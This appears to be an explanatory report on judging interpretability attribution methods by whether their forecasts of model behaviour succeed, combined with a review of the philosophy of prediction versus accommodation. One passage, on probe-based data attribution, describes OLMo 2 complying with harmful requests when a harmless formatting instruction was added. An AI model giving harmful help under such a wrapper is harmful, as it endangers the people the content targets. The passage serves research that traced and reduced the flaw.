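# Testing interpretability methods by forecast: when predictions of a model's behaviour count for or against an attribution technique

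## Attribution methods and the claims they make about behaviour

An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained AI model and returns an account of why the model behaves as it does. Such methods are needed because engineers don't write the rules a model follows. A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure nudges them over many examples until the outputs are as wanted. An engineer can print every parameter and still not know why the model rejected one loan application and approved the next.

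United States rules require a creditor to give a refused loan applicant the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that computes those reasons from the lending model itself. If the computed reasons are wrong, the applicant tries to fix the wrong thing, so they need to be checked. One way is to compare them with model behaviour that is already known. Another is to use them to predict the result of a test that nobody has yet run, and then run the test.

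### Inputs, components and training examples

The Wells Fargo procedure is an attribution method, which means it divides responsibility for a behaviour among a set of candidates and gives each a score. The candidates can be parts of the input, components inside the model, or examples from the training data. Separate research communities grew up around these types of candidate, but Zhang, Han and colleagues argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the communities share their main techniques. A researcher can remove or alter a candidate and measure the effect, use calculus to find how sensitive the output is to a tiny change, or fit a simple linear model to the results of many alterations.

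Attribution to the input is the easiest kind to picture. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Llama-3-8B a text of 98 sentences and a question about the weather in Antarctica. Their method deletes random subsets of the sentences, records the original answer's probability after each deletion, and fits a linear model whose weights, one per sentence, are the attribution scores. After 32 deletions, two sentences stood out as mainly responsible for the answer.

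*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of attribution to components. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, whose units ("features") often correspond to recognisable concepts, and graphed which features promote which. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote the answer Austin. The researchers then suppressed the group of Texas features in the real model and switched on a California group, which they had found with a parallel prompt about Oakland. With these changes, the model answered Sacramento.

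*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces a model's behaviour to training examples. The open model OLMo 2 was trained, at a late stage, on 378,341 preference pairs, each a prompt with one preferred and one rejected response. Afterwards, it sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri expressed this fault as a direction in the model's internal activity and ranked every pair by how closely the push it gave the model in training lined up with that direction. They removed the top 30,000 pairs and retrained. The rate of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 7.63% to 2.86%, but only to 6.67% when they removed 30,000 pairs at random instead.

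### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the process that produced the behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that faithfulness differs from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can fail to describe any of that process.

Early evidence that attribution methods can mislead came from image models. Saliency maps are heat maps that mark the pixels on which a classification supposedly rests, and they tend to look convincing. Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), recount experiments in which many such maps hardly changed when the experimenters scrambled all of the model's parameters. An edge detector, which contains no information about the model, often produced much the same picture. The gradient formulas behind the maps emphasise edges, which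 people also find salient, so the maps would look convincing whether or not they explained the classification.

Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, so they use proxies, one of which involves forecasting. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes calling an explanation faithful if people who have read it can forecast the model's answers to similar questions better than people who have not. The test is practical, but an explanation could pass it while describing the wrong process, if that process gives the same answers as the model on the questions tested.

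### From a score to a forecast

An attribution score is a number attached to a phrase, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of these scores can be read in several ways. It might be a forecast of how far the output will move when each part changes, a ranking of the parts, or just a way of picking out the top ones. Even the picked-out parts are ambiguous, since they may be parts that the answer depends on or parts that would suffice for it. For example, a document may state a fact twice, and the explanation may pick out one of the two sentences. The answer survives when only that sentence is kept, so the explanation passes a test of sufficiency. But the answer also survives when only that sentence is deleted, because the duplicate remains, so the explanation fails a test of dependence. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations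 in opposite orders. Anyone testing a method therefore has to decide what its scores mean before running the test.

The most natural reading is that a high score for a phrase implies that deleting the phrase changes the answer. In *ContextCite* the implied forecast is explicit. Its linear model has the form

log-odds of the original answer = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes, and wᵢ is the sentence's score. Suppose the model gives its answer with probability 0.9, which is log-odds of about 2.2, and one sentence has a score of 3. Without that sentence the forecast is 2.2 − 3 = −0.8, a probability of about 0.31. If a further sentence scores 1.5, deleting both should bring the probability down to about 0.09. Whether the answer changes at 0.31 is a separate question, since that depends on how strong the rival answers are. Cohen-Wang and colleagues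 check such forecasts by deleting random sets of sentences and correlating the forecast order of the effects with the order they observe.

If a method scores a phrase by deleting it and running the model again, the score measures the effect of that deletion and is not a forecast. It becomes a forecast, which requires extra assumptions, when someone extends it to an untried deletion or estimates it without running the model.

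How well attribution scores predict the effect of removing a component can depend on the kind of removal, because deleting its signal outright and replacing it with an average have different effects. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much this matters in a network that models the fruit fly's visual system. The network has 604 classes of connection, few enough to remove each in turn and compare the measured effects with the scores. When the test replaced a connection's signal with an average, scores computed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, compared with 0.126 for scores computed for setting the connection to zero. The mismatched scores were poor guides to how much each connection mattered, but they identified the 20 most important connections nearly as well as the matched scores did (0.933 against 0.970, on a scale where 0.5 is chance).

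The sum above also assumes additivity, meaning that the effects of separate deletions add up, as they very nearly did for the two Antarctica sentences. This fails when a fact is duplicated, because deleting either copy alone does nothing, while deleting both removes the answer. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, warn that the usual shortcuts can fail when parts of a prompt interact in this way. Their algorithm estimates the effect of every single-token deletion to within a chosen error, using a number of model runs that does not grow with the length of the prompt. But the guarantee requires a condition they call stability. If each token is turned down gradually instead of deleted, the model's response can be written as a series with a linear term, a term for pairs, a term for triples and so on. Stability requires the term of degree r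 to be no larger than α(B)/Bʳ for every positive B, so that high-order interactions fade quickly. Measurements on the small model Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this condition. The condition also depends on how the experimenter turns tokens down, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

A third assumption, that a feature's score shows how the output would respond to a small change in that feature, is easy to miss because two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, seem designed to make it unnecessary. Both guarantee completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on some baseline. Suppose a model's only input is an applicant's income, and its approval score rises steeply up to a middling income and then declines gently. For an applicant just past the peak, with a baseline income of zero, completeness forces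 a large positive score on income, even though a pay rise would lower the approval score. The attribution reflects the total change from the baseline rather than the effect of a small change from the applicant's current income. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks and without further assumptions, no rule for inferring local behaviour from complete and linear scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. (Linear here means that, where features do not interact, each gets the score it would get on its own.) This worst-case result does not show that the scores are wrong for any particular model, although the same researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. They suggest querying the model repeatedly near the input of interest, so an attribution method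 ought to predict local behaviour better than such querying does.

Attribution to training data is also harder to test, because the forecast concerns a model that does not exist until someone retrains it. Retraining is noisy. When Xiao and Aranguri removed 12,000 random pairs, the rate of harmful responses rose slightly, to 8.18%. Their scores also measure similarity rather than the size of an effect, so they support at most a comparative forecast that removing high-ranked pairs will reduce the fault more than removing random ones.

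### Explaining afterwards and forecasting

"Prediction" has two meanings in this field. In machine learning it means whatever the model produces for a given input, such as a label, a word or a number, while in the rest of science it means a statement of what will happen under specified conditions, which can be used to test a theory. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. To keep the meanings separate, this report uses "output" for what the model produces and "forecast" for a statement of what a model will do in a specified test, fixed without knowledge of the result. A retrospective explanation accounts for behaviour that was already known when the explanation was given.

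Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a translation system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The Spanish sentence has to mark the doctor's gender, which the English doesn't specify, and the system uses the masculine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron, a single unit in the network, whose activity makes the system write the masculine "el". The neuron fires for both doctors and males. If it detects the profession, the system is inferring gender from jobs, which is the bias people worry about, but if it detects gender, the system is doing what Spanish grammar requires.

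The gender and profession readings both fit every sentence that resembles the training data, so ten thousand more such sentences would not help to choose between them. A sentence about a male nurse would help, because the neuron should fire if it responds to men but not if it responds to doctors. For a woman doctor the forecasts are reversed, and a neuron that fired in both cases would refute both readings. The choice matters in practice because an engineer who suppresses the neuron to remove a bias may instead damage the system's handling of men in general. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether a successful forecast also deserves more credit than an equally good fit to known facts, but here the forecast is needed only to tell the two readings apart.

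Lee and colleagues derive three standards from cases like this. A claim about a model's workings should be falsifiable, so that a targeted test could prove it wrong, as Morcos and Leavitt had already urged. It should be reproducible, meaning that the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances. And it should be predictive, specifying what should happen in conditions nobody has yet examined. The distinction between the last two standards is not entirely clear. At one point Lee and colleagues say that a reproducible interpretation should also hold on unfamiliar inputs, but at another they write that both readings of the neuron are reproducible and that only unfamiliar inputs can decide between them. The later statement is more useful because it makes the predictive standard a separate test.

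They then grade four families of method:

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (re-express a model's internal activity as a large dictionary of rarely active features) | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (route decisions through concepts that experts have labelled) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention (reads importance from the weights a model places on parts of its input) | No | No | No |
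| Probing (trains a small classifier to read a property from internal activity) | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards, and none gets a clear yes for prediction. The grades are a position paper's judgements, not measurements. Five of the twelve are "maybe", and replacing those with firmer grades requires actual forecasts.

### Two ways a forecast can bear on a method

Researchers can derive the forecast from the method itself and test it by experiment. In the Sacramento swap, for example, if the model reaches its answer through a Texas step, replacing Texas with California should produce California's capital. Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of their interventions, which left them one fewer way to fit their explanation to the results. They acknowledge that some agreement is trivial because their interventions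 guarantee certain internal effects in advance, and they put most weight on the effects on the model's output. They selected their published cases from the successes of a tool that gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tests a harder kind of forecast, predicting which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar inputs using only its internal activity on familiar ones.

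The alternative is to compare the method's result with an outside forecast, one made by people or theories that did not use the method. Lindsey and colleagues made such a comparison when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. They expected the model to improvise, choosing its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The attribution graph instead pointed to features for "rabbit" that were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The disagreement alone could not show whether the expectation or the graph was wrong. Interventions at the line break then changed the probability of the final word, which supported the graph, at least for poems of this sort. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

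Outside forecasts can fail badly. Real flies turn in response to a stationary sawtooth pattern of light and dark. Before running the test, Dhawan recorded a forecast that at least 35 of 50 fly-vision models would report the same turning direction as real flies and reverse it when the pattern was reversed. For each orientation of the pattern, three models met the criterion, but no model met it for both. Grading an attribution method by its agreement with that forecast would have penalised the method for describing the models correctly. A mismatch counts against a method only to the extent that the outside forecast was likely to be right, so any score based on mismatches has to include that likelihood.

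## Why a successful forecast may support a theory more than a fit to known facts

Johann Balmer used measured wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off to construct a formula that reproduced them. The formula also gave the wavelengths of other lines in hydrogen's spectrum that he did not know about. Howson (1989), in *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, recalls that the philosopher Carl Hempel asked whether these other lines would have supported the formula just as strongly if Balmer had also used them to construct it.

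Many scientists and philosophers have answered that the support would have been weaker, even though the formula and the lines would have been the same. This view, called predictivism, holds that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it, which is called accommodation.

### From Whewell to Popper

The dispute grew out of nineteenth-century science. Physicists explained light as a wave in an invisible elastic medium, the ether, and critics of such explanations objected that anyone can adjust a hypothesis about unobservable things until it fits the observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes William Whewell's reply. He argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. He compared the scientist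 to someone copying a long inscription whose last half-dozen letters are covered. If the copyist guesses them correctly, he must have worked out what the inscription means.

John Stuart Mill replied that an interpretation which makes sense of nearly all the letters in a long inscription already has strong support, and that correctly predicting six more adds little. Even a wrong interpretation that fitted all the visible letters would probably fit the few hidden ones. His main example was light. The wave theory had led physicists to predict that two rays can meet and produce darkness, and experiments confirmed this. Mill thought the result showed only that light and elastic fluids obey some of the same laws, which earlier facts had already shown, and not that such a fluid exists. He pointed out that gravity, illumination and heat all weaken with the square of distance, yet nobody infers that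 they share a mechanism.

Physicists later gave up the ether and kept the wave laws, so Mill was right to separate the two. But part of Whewell's argument stands, because a surprising success does make it unlikely that a theory fits by luck. Such a success cannot rule out a false theory that has the right consequences, just as correct forecasts cannot rule out an unfaithful explanation.

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes argued that a hypothesis gains no support merely from being proposed before the evidence is examined. He was answering C. S. Peirce, who had held that the cases that suggest a generalisation must not also be used to prove it. One of Peirce's examples was Lyon Playfair's observation that the specific gravities of diamond, graphite and charcoal (3.48, 2.29 and 1.88) are close to the square, cube and fourth roots of 12, carbon's atomic weight. Playfair inferred that other elements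 would follow the same rule. Keynes agreed that this was a bad inference, but he blamed the small number of instances and the lack of any connection with the rest of chemistry. On his view, a lucky guess at the same rule before any measurements were made would have been no better. He thought that hypotheses proposed in advance seem stronger because people usually have some prior reason for proposing them, and that the extra support comes from that reason.

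This explains many cases, but it assumes that whoever judges the hypothesis can see the prior reason and tell how good it is. Most later defences of predictivism start from situations in which the judge cannot do this.

Karl Popper wanted to know what makes a theory scientific. He thought followers of Freud and Marx could explain any event after it happened, whereas Einstein's theory of relativity implied particular observations that might have turned out otherwise. He therefore counted a confirmation only if it came from a risky prediction, one that people ignorant of the theory would have expected to fail. He believed that no evidence, including a successful prediction, can make a theory probable, so a theory that passes its tests earns only tentative acceptance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he could not reconcile even this with his rejection of inductive support.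 His idea of risk remains useful despite this problem, and it does not obviously depend on when a fact became known, since an old fact can be just as surprising to people who don't have the theory.

### Which facts count as new

Popper's own criterion was temporal novelty, which a result has if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. The standard counterexample is the perihelion of Mercury, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, which moves slowly around the sun in a way that Newton's theory of gravity does not fully explain. Astronomers knew this well before Einstein developed general relativity, which does explain it, so by the temporal criterion it could not be a prediction of his theory. But on the usual account Einstein did not use Mercury's motion to construct the theory, so he did not adjust the theory to fit it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation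 over Prediction*, argues that any benefit a prediction brings is present in such a case. If astronomers had first measured the motion a few years after Einstein published instead of decades before, it is difficult to see why the agreement should have counted for more.

Evidence is use-novel if nobody used it to build the theory, whenever it was collected. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, report that philosophers now mostly understand prediction in this sense. It includes results the theorist knew but did not use, so it is broader than forecasting, which requires committing to a result without knowing it.

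The wider definition is harder to apply, because establishing what a theorist used is much harder than checking dates. Someone who knows a result may tailor a theory to it without noticing. Historians have disputed this even in the case of Einstein and Mercury. Douglas and Magnus describe an imaginary scientist who gathers evidence in secret, adjusts her theory to it, and then publicly predicts the result and obtains it again. We feel that she has cheated, and that she has claimed more support for her theory than it has. An outsider could not distinguish her from an honest forecaster. Registering a forecast before the experiment doesn't solve this problem if the experimenter has already run the experiment once.

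Jarrett Leplin raised a different objection, that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions have no apparent bearing on whether the theory is true. John Worrall, who helped to develop the idea of use-novelty, answers by asking whether the theorist needed the evidence to arrive at the theory, whether or not he used it. This test depends on the theory's structure rather than the theorist's biography.

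### Support from facts used in building a theory

The most extreme form of predictivism is the null support thesis, the view that a theory gets no support from facts it was built to fit. Ronald Giere defended it by arguing that such facts had no chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson replied that this confuses an experiment, which could have come out in several ways, with the one result it gave. Once the hypothesis and the result are both fixed, Howson argued, they either agree or they don't, and chance no longer applies.

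Howson also gives a simple counterexample in two versions. In the first, someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and uses the proportion of black tickets drawn to estimate the proportion in the urn. The estimate comes straight from the data, and the data support it well, provided that each draw has the same chance of giving a black ticket. In the second version, from *Reply to Hudson* (Howson 2007), someone takes every ball out of an urn, counts r white and s black, and concludes that a fraction r/(r + s) of the balls were white. The data used to construct this hypothesis prove it.

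Dellsén adds that the thesis would have absurd consequences for ordinary research. Suppose a hypothesis has correctly predicted a long series of results, and its author then revises it to cover one more result while still fitting the rest. The revised hypothesis accommodates all the results, so under the thesis it would have no support, while the original would keep all its support despite covering less. Douglas and Magnus report that participants in the debate no longer defend the thesis.

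A similar conclusion seemed to follow from Bayesian theory, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities. On the standard Bayesian definition, evidence e supports a hypothesis h if

P(h | e) > P(h)

where P(h | e) is the probability of h given e. By definition, P(h | e) = P(h and e)/P(e). If we already know e, then P(e) = 1 and P(h and e) = P(h), so P(h | e) equals P(h) and e gives no support. This is the problem of old evidence. If the formula were the whole story, Mercury could not have supported general relativity at all, whether or not Einstein had used it.

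Howson's solution was to use the probabilities that would be reasonable for someone who did not know e. Suppose that such a person would give h a probability of 0.2, and that e is certain if h is true but has only a 0.1 chance if h is false. Then the probability of h given e is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.71, so the old evidence strongly supports h. It is hard to decide what someone would have believed without e, particularly when e has shaped the rest of their beliefs. The calculation also does not include whether whoever proposed h used e, so a predictivist has to explain where that information would enter.

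Strong predictivism is the view that predicting facts is better in itself than accommodating known ones, while weak predictivism is the view that prediction is a sign of some other virtue. Dellsén finds the strong version unpromising because accounts of what justifies a belief generally don't refer to how someone came up with it. Most philosophers who defend predictivism hold a weak version, but they disagree over which virtue prediction is a sign of.

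### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, proposes that the virtue is a reliable method. He imagines an ordinary coin tossed 99 times, with results that look random. One subject, who has watched the tosses, lists the 99 results and predicts heads for the 100th. Another subject writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one, also with heads for the 100th, and the first 99 prove correct.

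Both subjects have now given the same sequence, and the same 99 results match it. But people who hear the story give the 100th toss about an even chance of matching the first subject's guess, and are almost certain it will match the second's. They suspect the second subject has some way of knowing how the coin will land.

Bayesian arithmetic supports them. Let R be the claim that the subject's method is completely reliable, and suppose for simplicity that the only alternative is random guessing. Before the tosses we think R very unlikely. A reliable forecaster is certain to get all 99 right, and a guesser has a chance of (1/2)⁹⁹, so what matters is how P(R) compares with

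(1/2)⁹⁹ (1 − P(R))

Even if P(R) is only one in a billion (10⁻⁹), the odds in favour of a reliable method after 99 correct forecasts are about 6 × 10²⁰ to 1, because the second quantity is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. A subject who has seen the results can repeat them whether or not the method is reliable, so their doing so leaves P(R) at one in a billion.

If r is the probability of R given the 99 results, the probability that the 100th toss matches is r + ½(1 − r), because a reliable method is certain to be right and a guess is right half the time. The value of r is practically 1 for the subject who forecast the tosses and practically 0 for the subject who read them back, so the probability of a match is practically 1 for the first subject and about ½ for the second.

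A successful forecast supports a theory by providing evidence that the method that produced the theory is reliable. This argument departs from the received view in the philosophy of science, which, as Maher notes, was that it does not matter how someone discovered a hypothesis. For attribution techniques, the method's reliability matters because an engineer who applies one to a new model needs to know whether to believe its account of that model's behaviour. If the technique would have produced a plausible account of known behaviour whether or not it worked, its past accounts of known behaviour are no evidence that it works, like the 99 results read back in the earlier example. A record of correct forecasts would be some evidence, although real records are much shorter and more mixed than the one in that example, and weighing them takes more arithmetic.

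Maher says that the argument needs assumptions and can fail without them. We must be unsure whether the method is reliable, since otherwise we would learn nothing from a success. The choice between asking for a forecast and showing the results must also give no information about the outcome. Maher imagines an experimenter who has already made all the tosses, and who shows the subject the first 99 if the 100th was heads and asks for a forecast if it was tails. Anyone who knows this should bet against the forecaster.

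Howson also worries about where the forecaster came from. If there were enough computers to print every possible sequence of 99 tosses, one of them must match the coin's results, but no one would conclude that it can foresee tosses. In this case the prior probability that the method is reliable is zero, and no run of successes can raise it. The example also shows that a perfect record can mislead if we hear about it only because it was perfect and aren't told how many other forecasters failed.

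Maher thinks that real scientists reason as his subjects' audience does. When Dmitri Mendeleev published a table of 62 elements in 1871, he said that gaps in its pattern stood for undiscovered elements, and he described three of them in detail. Chemists were sceptical because they had little respect for the method of looking for patterns among the elements. When John Newlands presented an earlier scheme, someone asked him whether he had tried putting them in alphabetical order. But after other chemists found two of Mendeleev's predicted elements, gallium and scandium, opinion changed so much that the Royal Society awarded him a medal without waiting for the third. Two more elements added little to the evidence from the original 62, and Maher attributes the change to the chemists' increased trust in the method.

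Historians disagree about how far the predictions persuaded chemists. Howson denies that Mendeleev's case resembles the coin-tosser's. The periodic law itself implied that elements with the properties of gallium and scandium would exist, and no one had another explanation for them. These elements would have been strong evidence for the law even if Mendeleev had known about them from the start. The coin-tosser's sequence has no such theory behind it, so we can judge it only by judging the person who wrote it down. A particular claim about an AI model, such as the one about the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, can resemble the periodic law, but the general reliability of the technique that suggested the claim looks more like the coin-tosser's case.

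Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and both subjects expect the alternation to continue. We now trust the subject who watched the tosses about as much as the one who forecast them. Lange concludes that the original difference in trust had little to do with prediction as such. A random-looking sequence seems to be what he calls an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which establishing one gives no reason to believe another, like "the sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number". Successful forecasts persuade us that the tosses in such a sequence are connected after all, whereas we can see the connection in an alternating sequence without any forecasts.

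Lange's example is compatible with Maher's result. If r is the chance that the subject has a reliable method, and d is the chance that the 100th toss matches without one, then the chance of a match is r + d(1 − r). Raising r from almost 0 to almost 1 makes a great difference when d is one half, but hardly matters when the sequence alternates, because d is then already close to 1. Maher's result is therefore important where the known facts by themselves give little guide to the next one. Lange also suggests that accommodation tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions. When experiments failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, Hendrik Lorentz added to his electrodynamics the hypothesis that moving bodies contract. Evidence for either part was no evidence for the other, which Lange thinks is why Einstein dismissed the addition as ad hoc.

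### Overfitting

Peter Lipton gave a plainer reason to distrust accommodation, which is that people fudge their theories to fit known facts. Some chemists believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When certain substances were found to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Scientists are under pressure to make such a repair only if they already know the awkward fact. Lipton argues that it is useful to know a repair took place, because scientists are poor judges of whether their own repairs are coherent. This knowledge may seem unnecessary in the case of negative weight, where the flaw is obvious whenever the idea was proposed. Douglas and Magnus likewise observe that scientists never see every strength and weakness of the theories they work with.

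Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, make the worry about fudging more exact. Measurements contain random error, so a curve that passes through every point on a graph has matched the errors as well as the underlying pattern. Such a curve is overfitted, and it will do badly on new data. A standard way to guard against this is the Akaike information criterion, which scores a family of curves as

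log P(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. A family with 2 parameters and a log-likelihood of −50 scores −52, while one with 10 parameters and a better log-likelihood of −45 scores −55. The simpler family should predict new data more accurately, despite its worse fit to the old.

Suppose that Penny constructs a theory from the first part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie constructs hers from all of it. According to Hitchcock and Sober, it makes no difference that only Penny made predictions if both arrive at the same theory, or if we can calculate the two theories' scores. But often we know neither the scores nor how the theories were made, so we can't check directly for overfitting. In that case Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

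How suspicious we should be of Annie depends on how often researchers in her field overfit when they have seen all the data. If most of them use some safeguard, her having seen it all may mean very little, and she has the advantage of more data to work from. Hitchcock and Sober take no stand on how common the various cases are. Penny's success is evidence that she balanced fit against simplicity only if doing so made her theory considerably more likely to succeed. If the second half of the data was easy to predict, it would not have made that much difference.

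Douglas and Magnus object that the argument covers only a small part of science. In one of Hitchcock and Sober's own examples, a woman measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She is right to accommodate her datum, but she has only extracted a fact from a measurement. Fitting a curve is the same kind of task, and neither yet produces a theory that explains anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more favourable to the argument and says that the entities a theory postulates can play the role of adjustable parameters. That seems right as an analogy, but there is no agreed way to count these entities, and a theory can't be scored without a count.

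### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo thinks we value prediction for the severe tests it can provide. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if the claim were false. Novel predictions often provide such tests, but data used to construct a claim can also test it severely. Her example is a class of students who have taken the SAT, an American university admissions test. Someone calculates and states the average of their scores. An average calculated this way would have fitted the scores whatever they had been, but a false average could not have fitted them, so the stated average has passed the most severe test possible.

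Giere's argument for the null support thesis conflates two meanings of "no matter what". A hypothesis built from data will fit them whatever the data are, but in this example it is wrong to say that the hypothesis will fit them whether or not it is true.

Mayo takes from the statistician Leslie Kish the example of a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found some strong correlations. With enough comparisons, some strong correlations are to be expected even if infant experience has no effect on later traits. If researchers make 100 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. A hypothesis chosen afterwards because it fits the results has not passed a severe test, and Mayo accepts the ordinary statistical rule against constructing hypotheses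 this way.

Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo changes her definition of severity between the two examples. With the SAT, she asks whether the hypothesis would fit if it were false. With the infants, she appears to ask whether the search method would produce a fit even if there were nothing to find. Mayo accepts that there are two versions but maintains that they express a single idea. The question about the search is more useful for judging an attribution technique, and it also applies to forecasts. If every rival account implies the same result, forecasting that result is a lenient test, however early someone makes the forecast.

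Severity also matters when a scientist explains why a forecast failed. General relativity predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and in 1919 two expeditions photographed a solar eclipse to test this. Both obtained results that supported the theory, but another set of images from the expedition to Sobral, Brazil, seemed to refute it. The astronomers rejected those images, arguing that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo argues that this explanation was legitimate, even though they devised it afterwards to account for an unwelcome result, because the claim about the mirror had itself passed a severe test. Robert Hudson replies that there were historical reasons to doubt the claim, and that constructing a hypothesis to fit the facts is at least a warning sign. They agree that a researcher may blame the apparatus only if there is evidence that it was faulty.

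### Free parameters

Worrall divides a theory into a core and free parameters, which are quantities the core leaves open. In the wave theory of light, the core is the claim that light is a periodic disturbance in a medium, and the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp is a free parameter. A physicist can calculate that wavelength by passing the light through two slits and measuring the pattern of bright and dark bands. The bands then support the statement that sodium light is a wave of that length only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. If the physicist then uses the calculated wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, the result supports the core as well.

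A result can also follow from a theory's core with no parameter to adjust. The planets sometimes appear to move backwards when seen from the earth. We should expect this if the earth is a planet that overtakes others, as Copernicus held. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, had to give the planets extra circular motions and adjust them until the backward movement came out right. Everyone had known about the backward movement for centuries, so its timing cannot explain why it was better evidence for Copernicus than for Ptolemy. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited (2013)*, Worrall denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. He argues that Maher's account is essentially a less well formulated version of his own, and that his own also gives the correct analysis of Lange's examples.

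In 1978 Worrall had gone further and written that facts used to construct a theory do not support it. One of his examples was again Mercury, whose motion a defender of Newton can explain by supposing a cloud of dust near the sun and choosing a suitable density for it. Yet nobody regards the motion as evidence for Newton's theory. Howson accepts this but argues that Worrall drew the wrong conclusion, because the motion can still support the particular version of the theory with the density filled in, even though it does not support the general theory with the density left open.

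Suppose theory A implies a result e outright, and theory B implies e only after someone uses e to set a parameter. Suppose also that each theory has a prior probability of 0.1 and e has a probability of 0.2. When e occurs, the probability of A rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If B with its parameter open makes e neither more nor less likely, its probability stays at 0.1, as Worrall says. The fitted version of B does gain support, rising from 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to 0.1, but it ends only as probable as B was before the fitting.

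Howson measures support by the rise in a theory's probability, which is 0.4 for A and 0.08 for the fitted version of B. The theory that predicted e therefore gets five times as much support. This ratio is 1/P(e), so the advantage grows as the result becomes less expected. But the calculation assumes that the two theories started with the same probability. If A had started at 0.01, it would have risen only to 0.05, and its gain of 0.04 would have been half that of the theory that accommodated e. Howson concludes that prediction has a real advantage, which a low prior probability can outweigh. Keynes would presumably have accepted that conclusion. Howson's argument also gives a practical reason to ask what a researcher was free to adjust, since choices such as how to remove a component can act as free parameters for an attribution method.

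### An advantage for accommodation

All of these arguments assume that the data are accurate and concern how much they support the theory. Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, we should have more confidence in accommodated data than in predicted data. A scientist who has announced what an experiment will show has a motive to make it come out that way, by inventing results, dropping inconvenient ones, or seeing what she hopes to see. A scientist who forms her hypothesis after the data are in has no such motive, because she can make the hypothesis fit without altering the data.

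Dellsén gives examples of each kind of misconduct. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön invented semiconductor measurements that agreed with accepted theory. Andrew Wakefield altered and left out data to make a vaccine seem to cause autism. René Blondlot was probably sincere when he reported N-rays, a new form of radiation that does not exist, and more than 40 other French scientists then reported seeing their effects. Even Gregor Mendel has been suspected. His laws of inheritance implied a ratio of 3 to 1 between two types of pea, and he reported 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of Mendel's results to match what Mendel expected. In a review of surveys, about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

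To get from doubtful data to a doubtful hypothesis, Dellsén uses a rule that Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence. The new probability of a hypothesis H is

P(H | D) × Q(D) + P(H | not D) × Q(not D)

where D says that the reported data are accurate, and Q is our confidence in that after reading the report. Suppose that H has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.2 if they aren't. With 98% confidence in the data, H comes out at about 0.79, and with 90% confidence it comes out at 0.74. The difference is small, but it favours accommodation.

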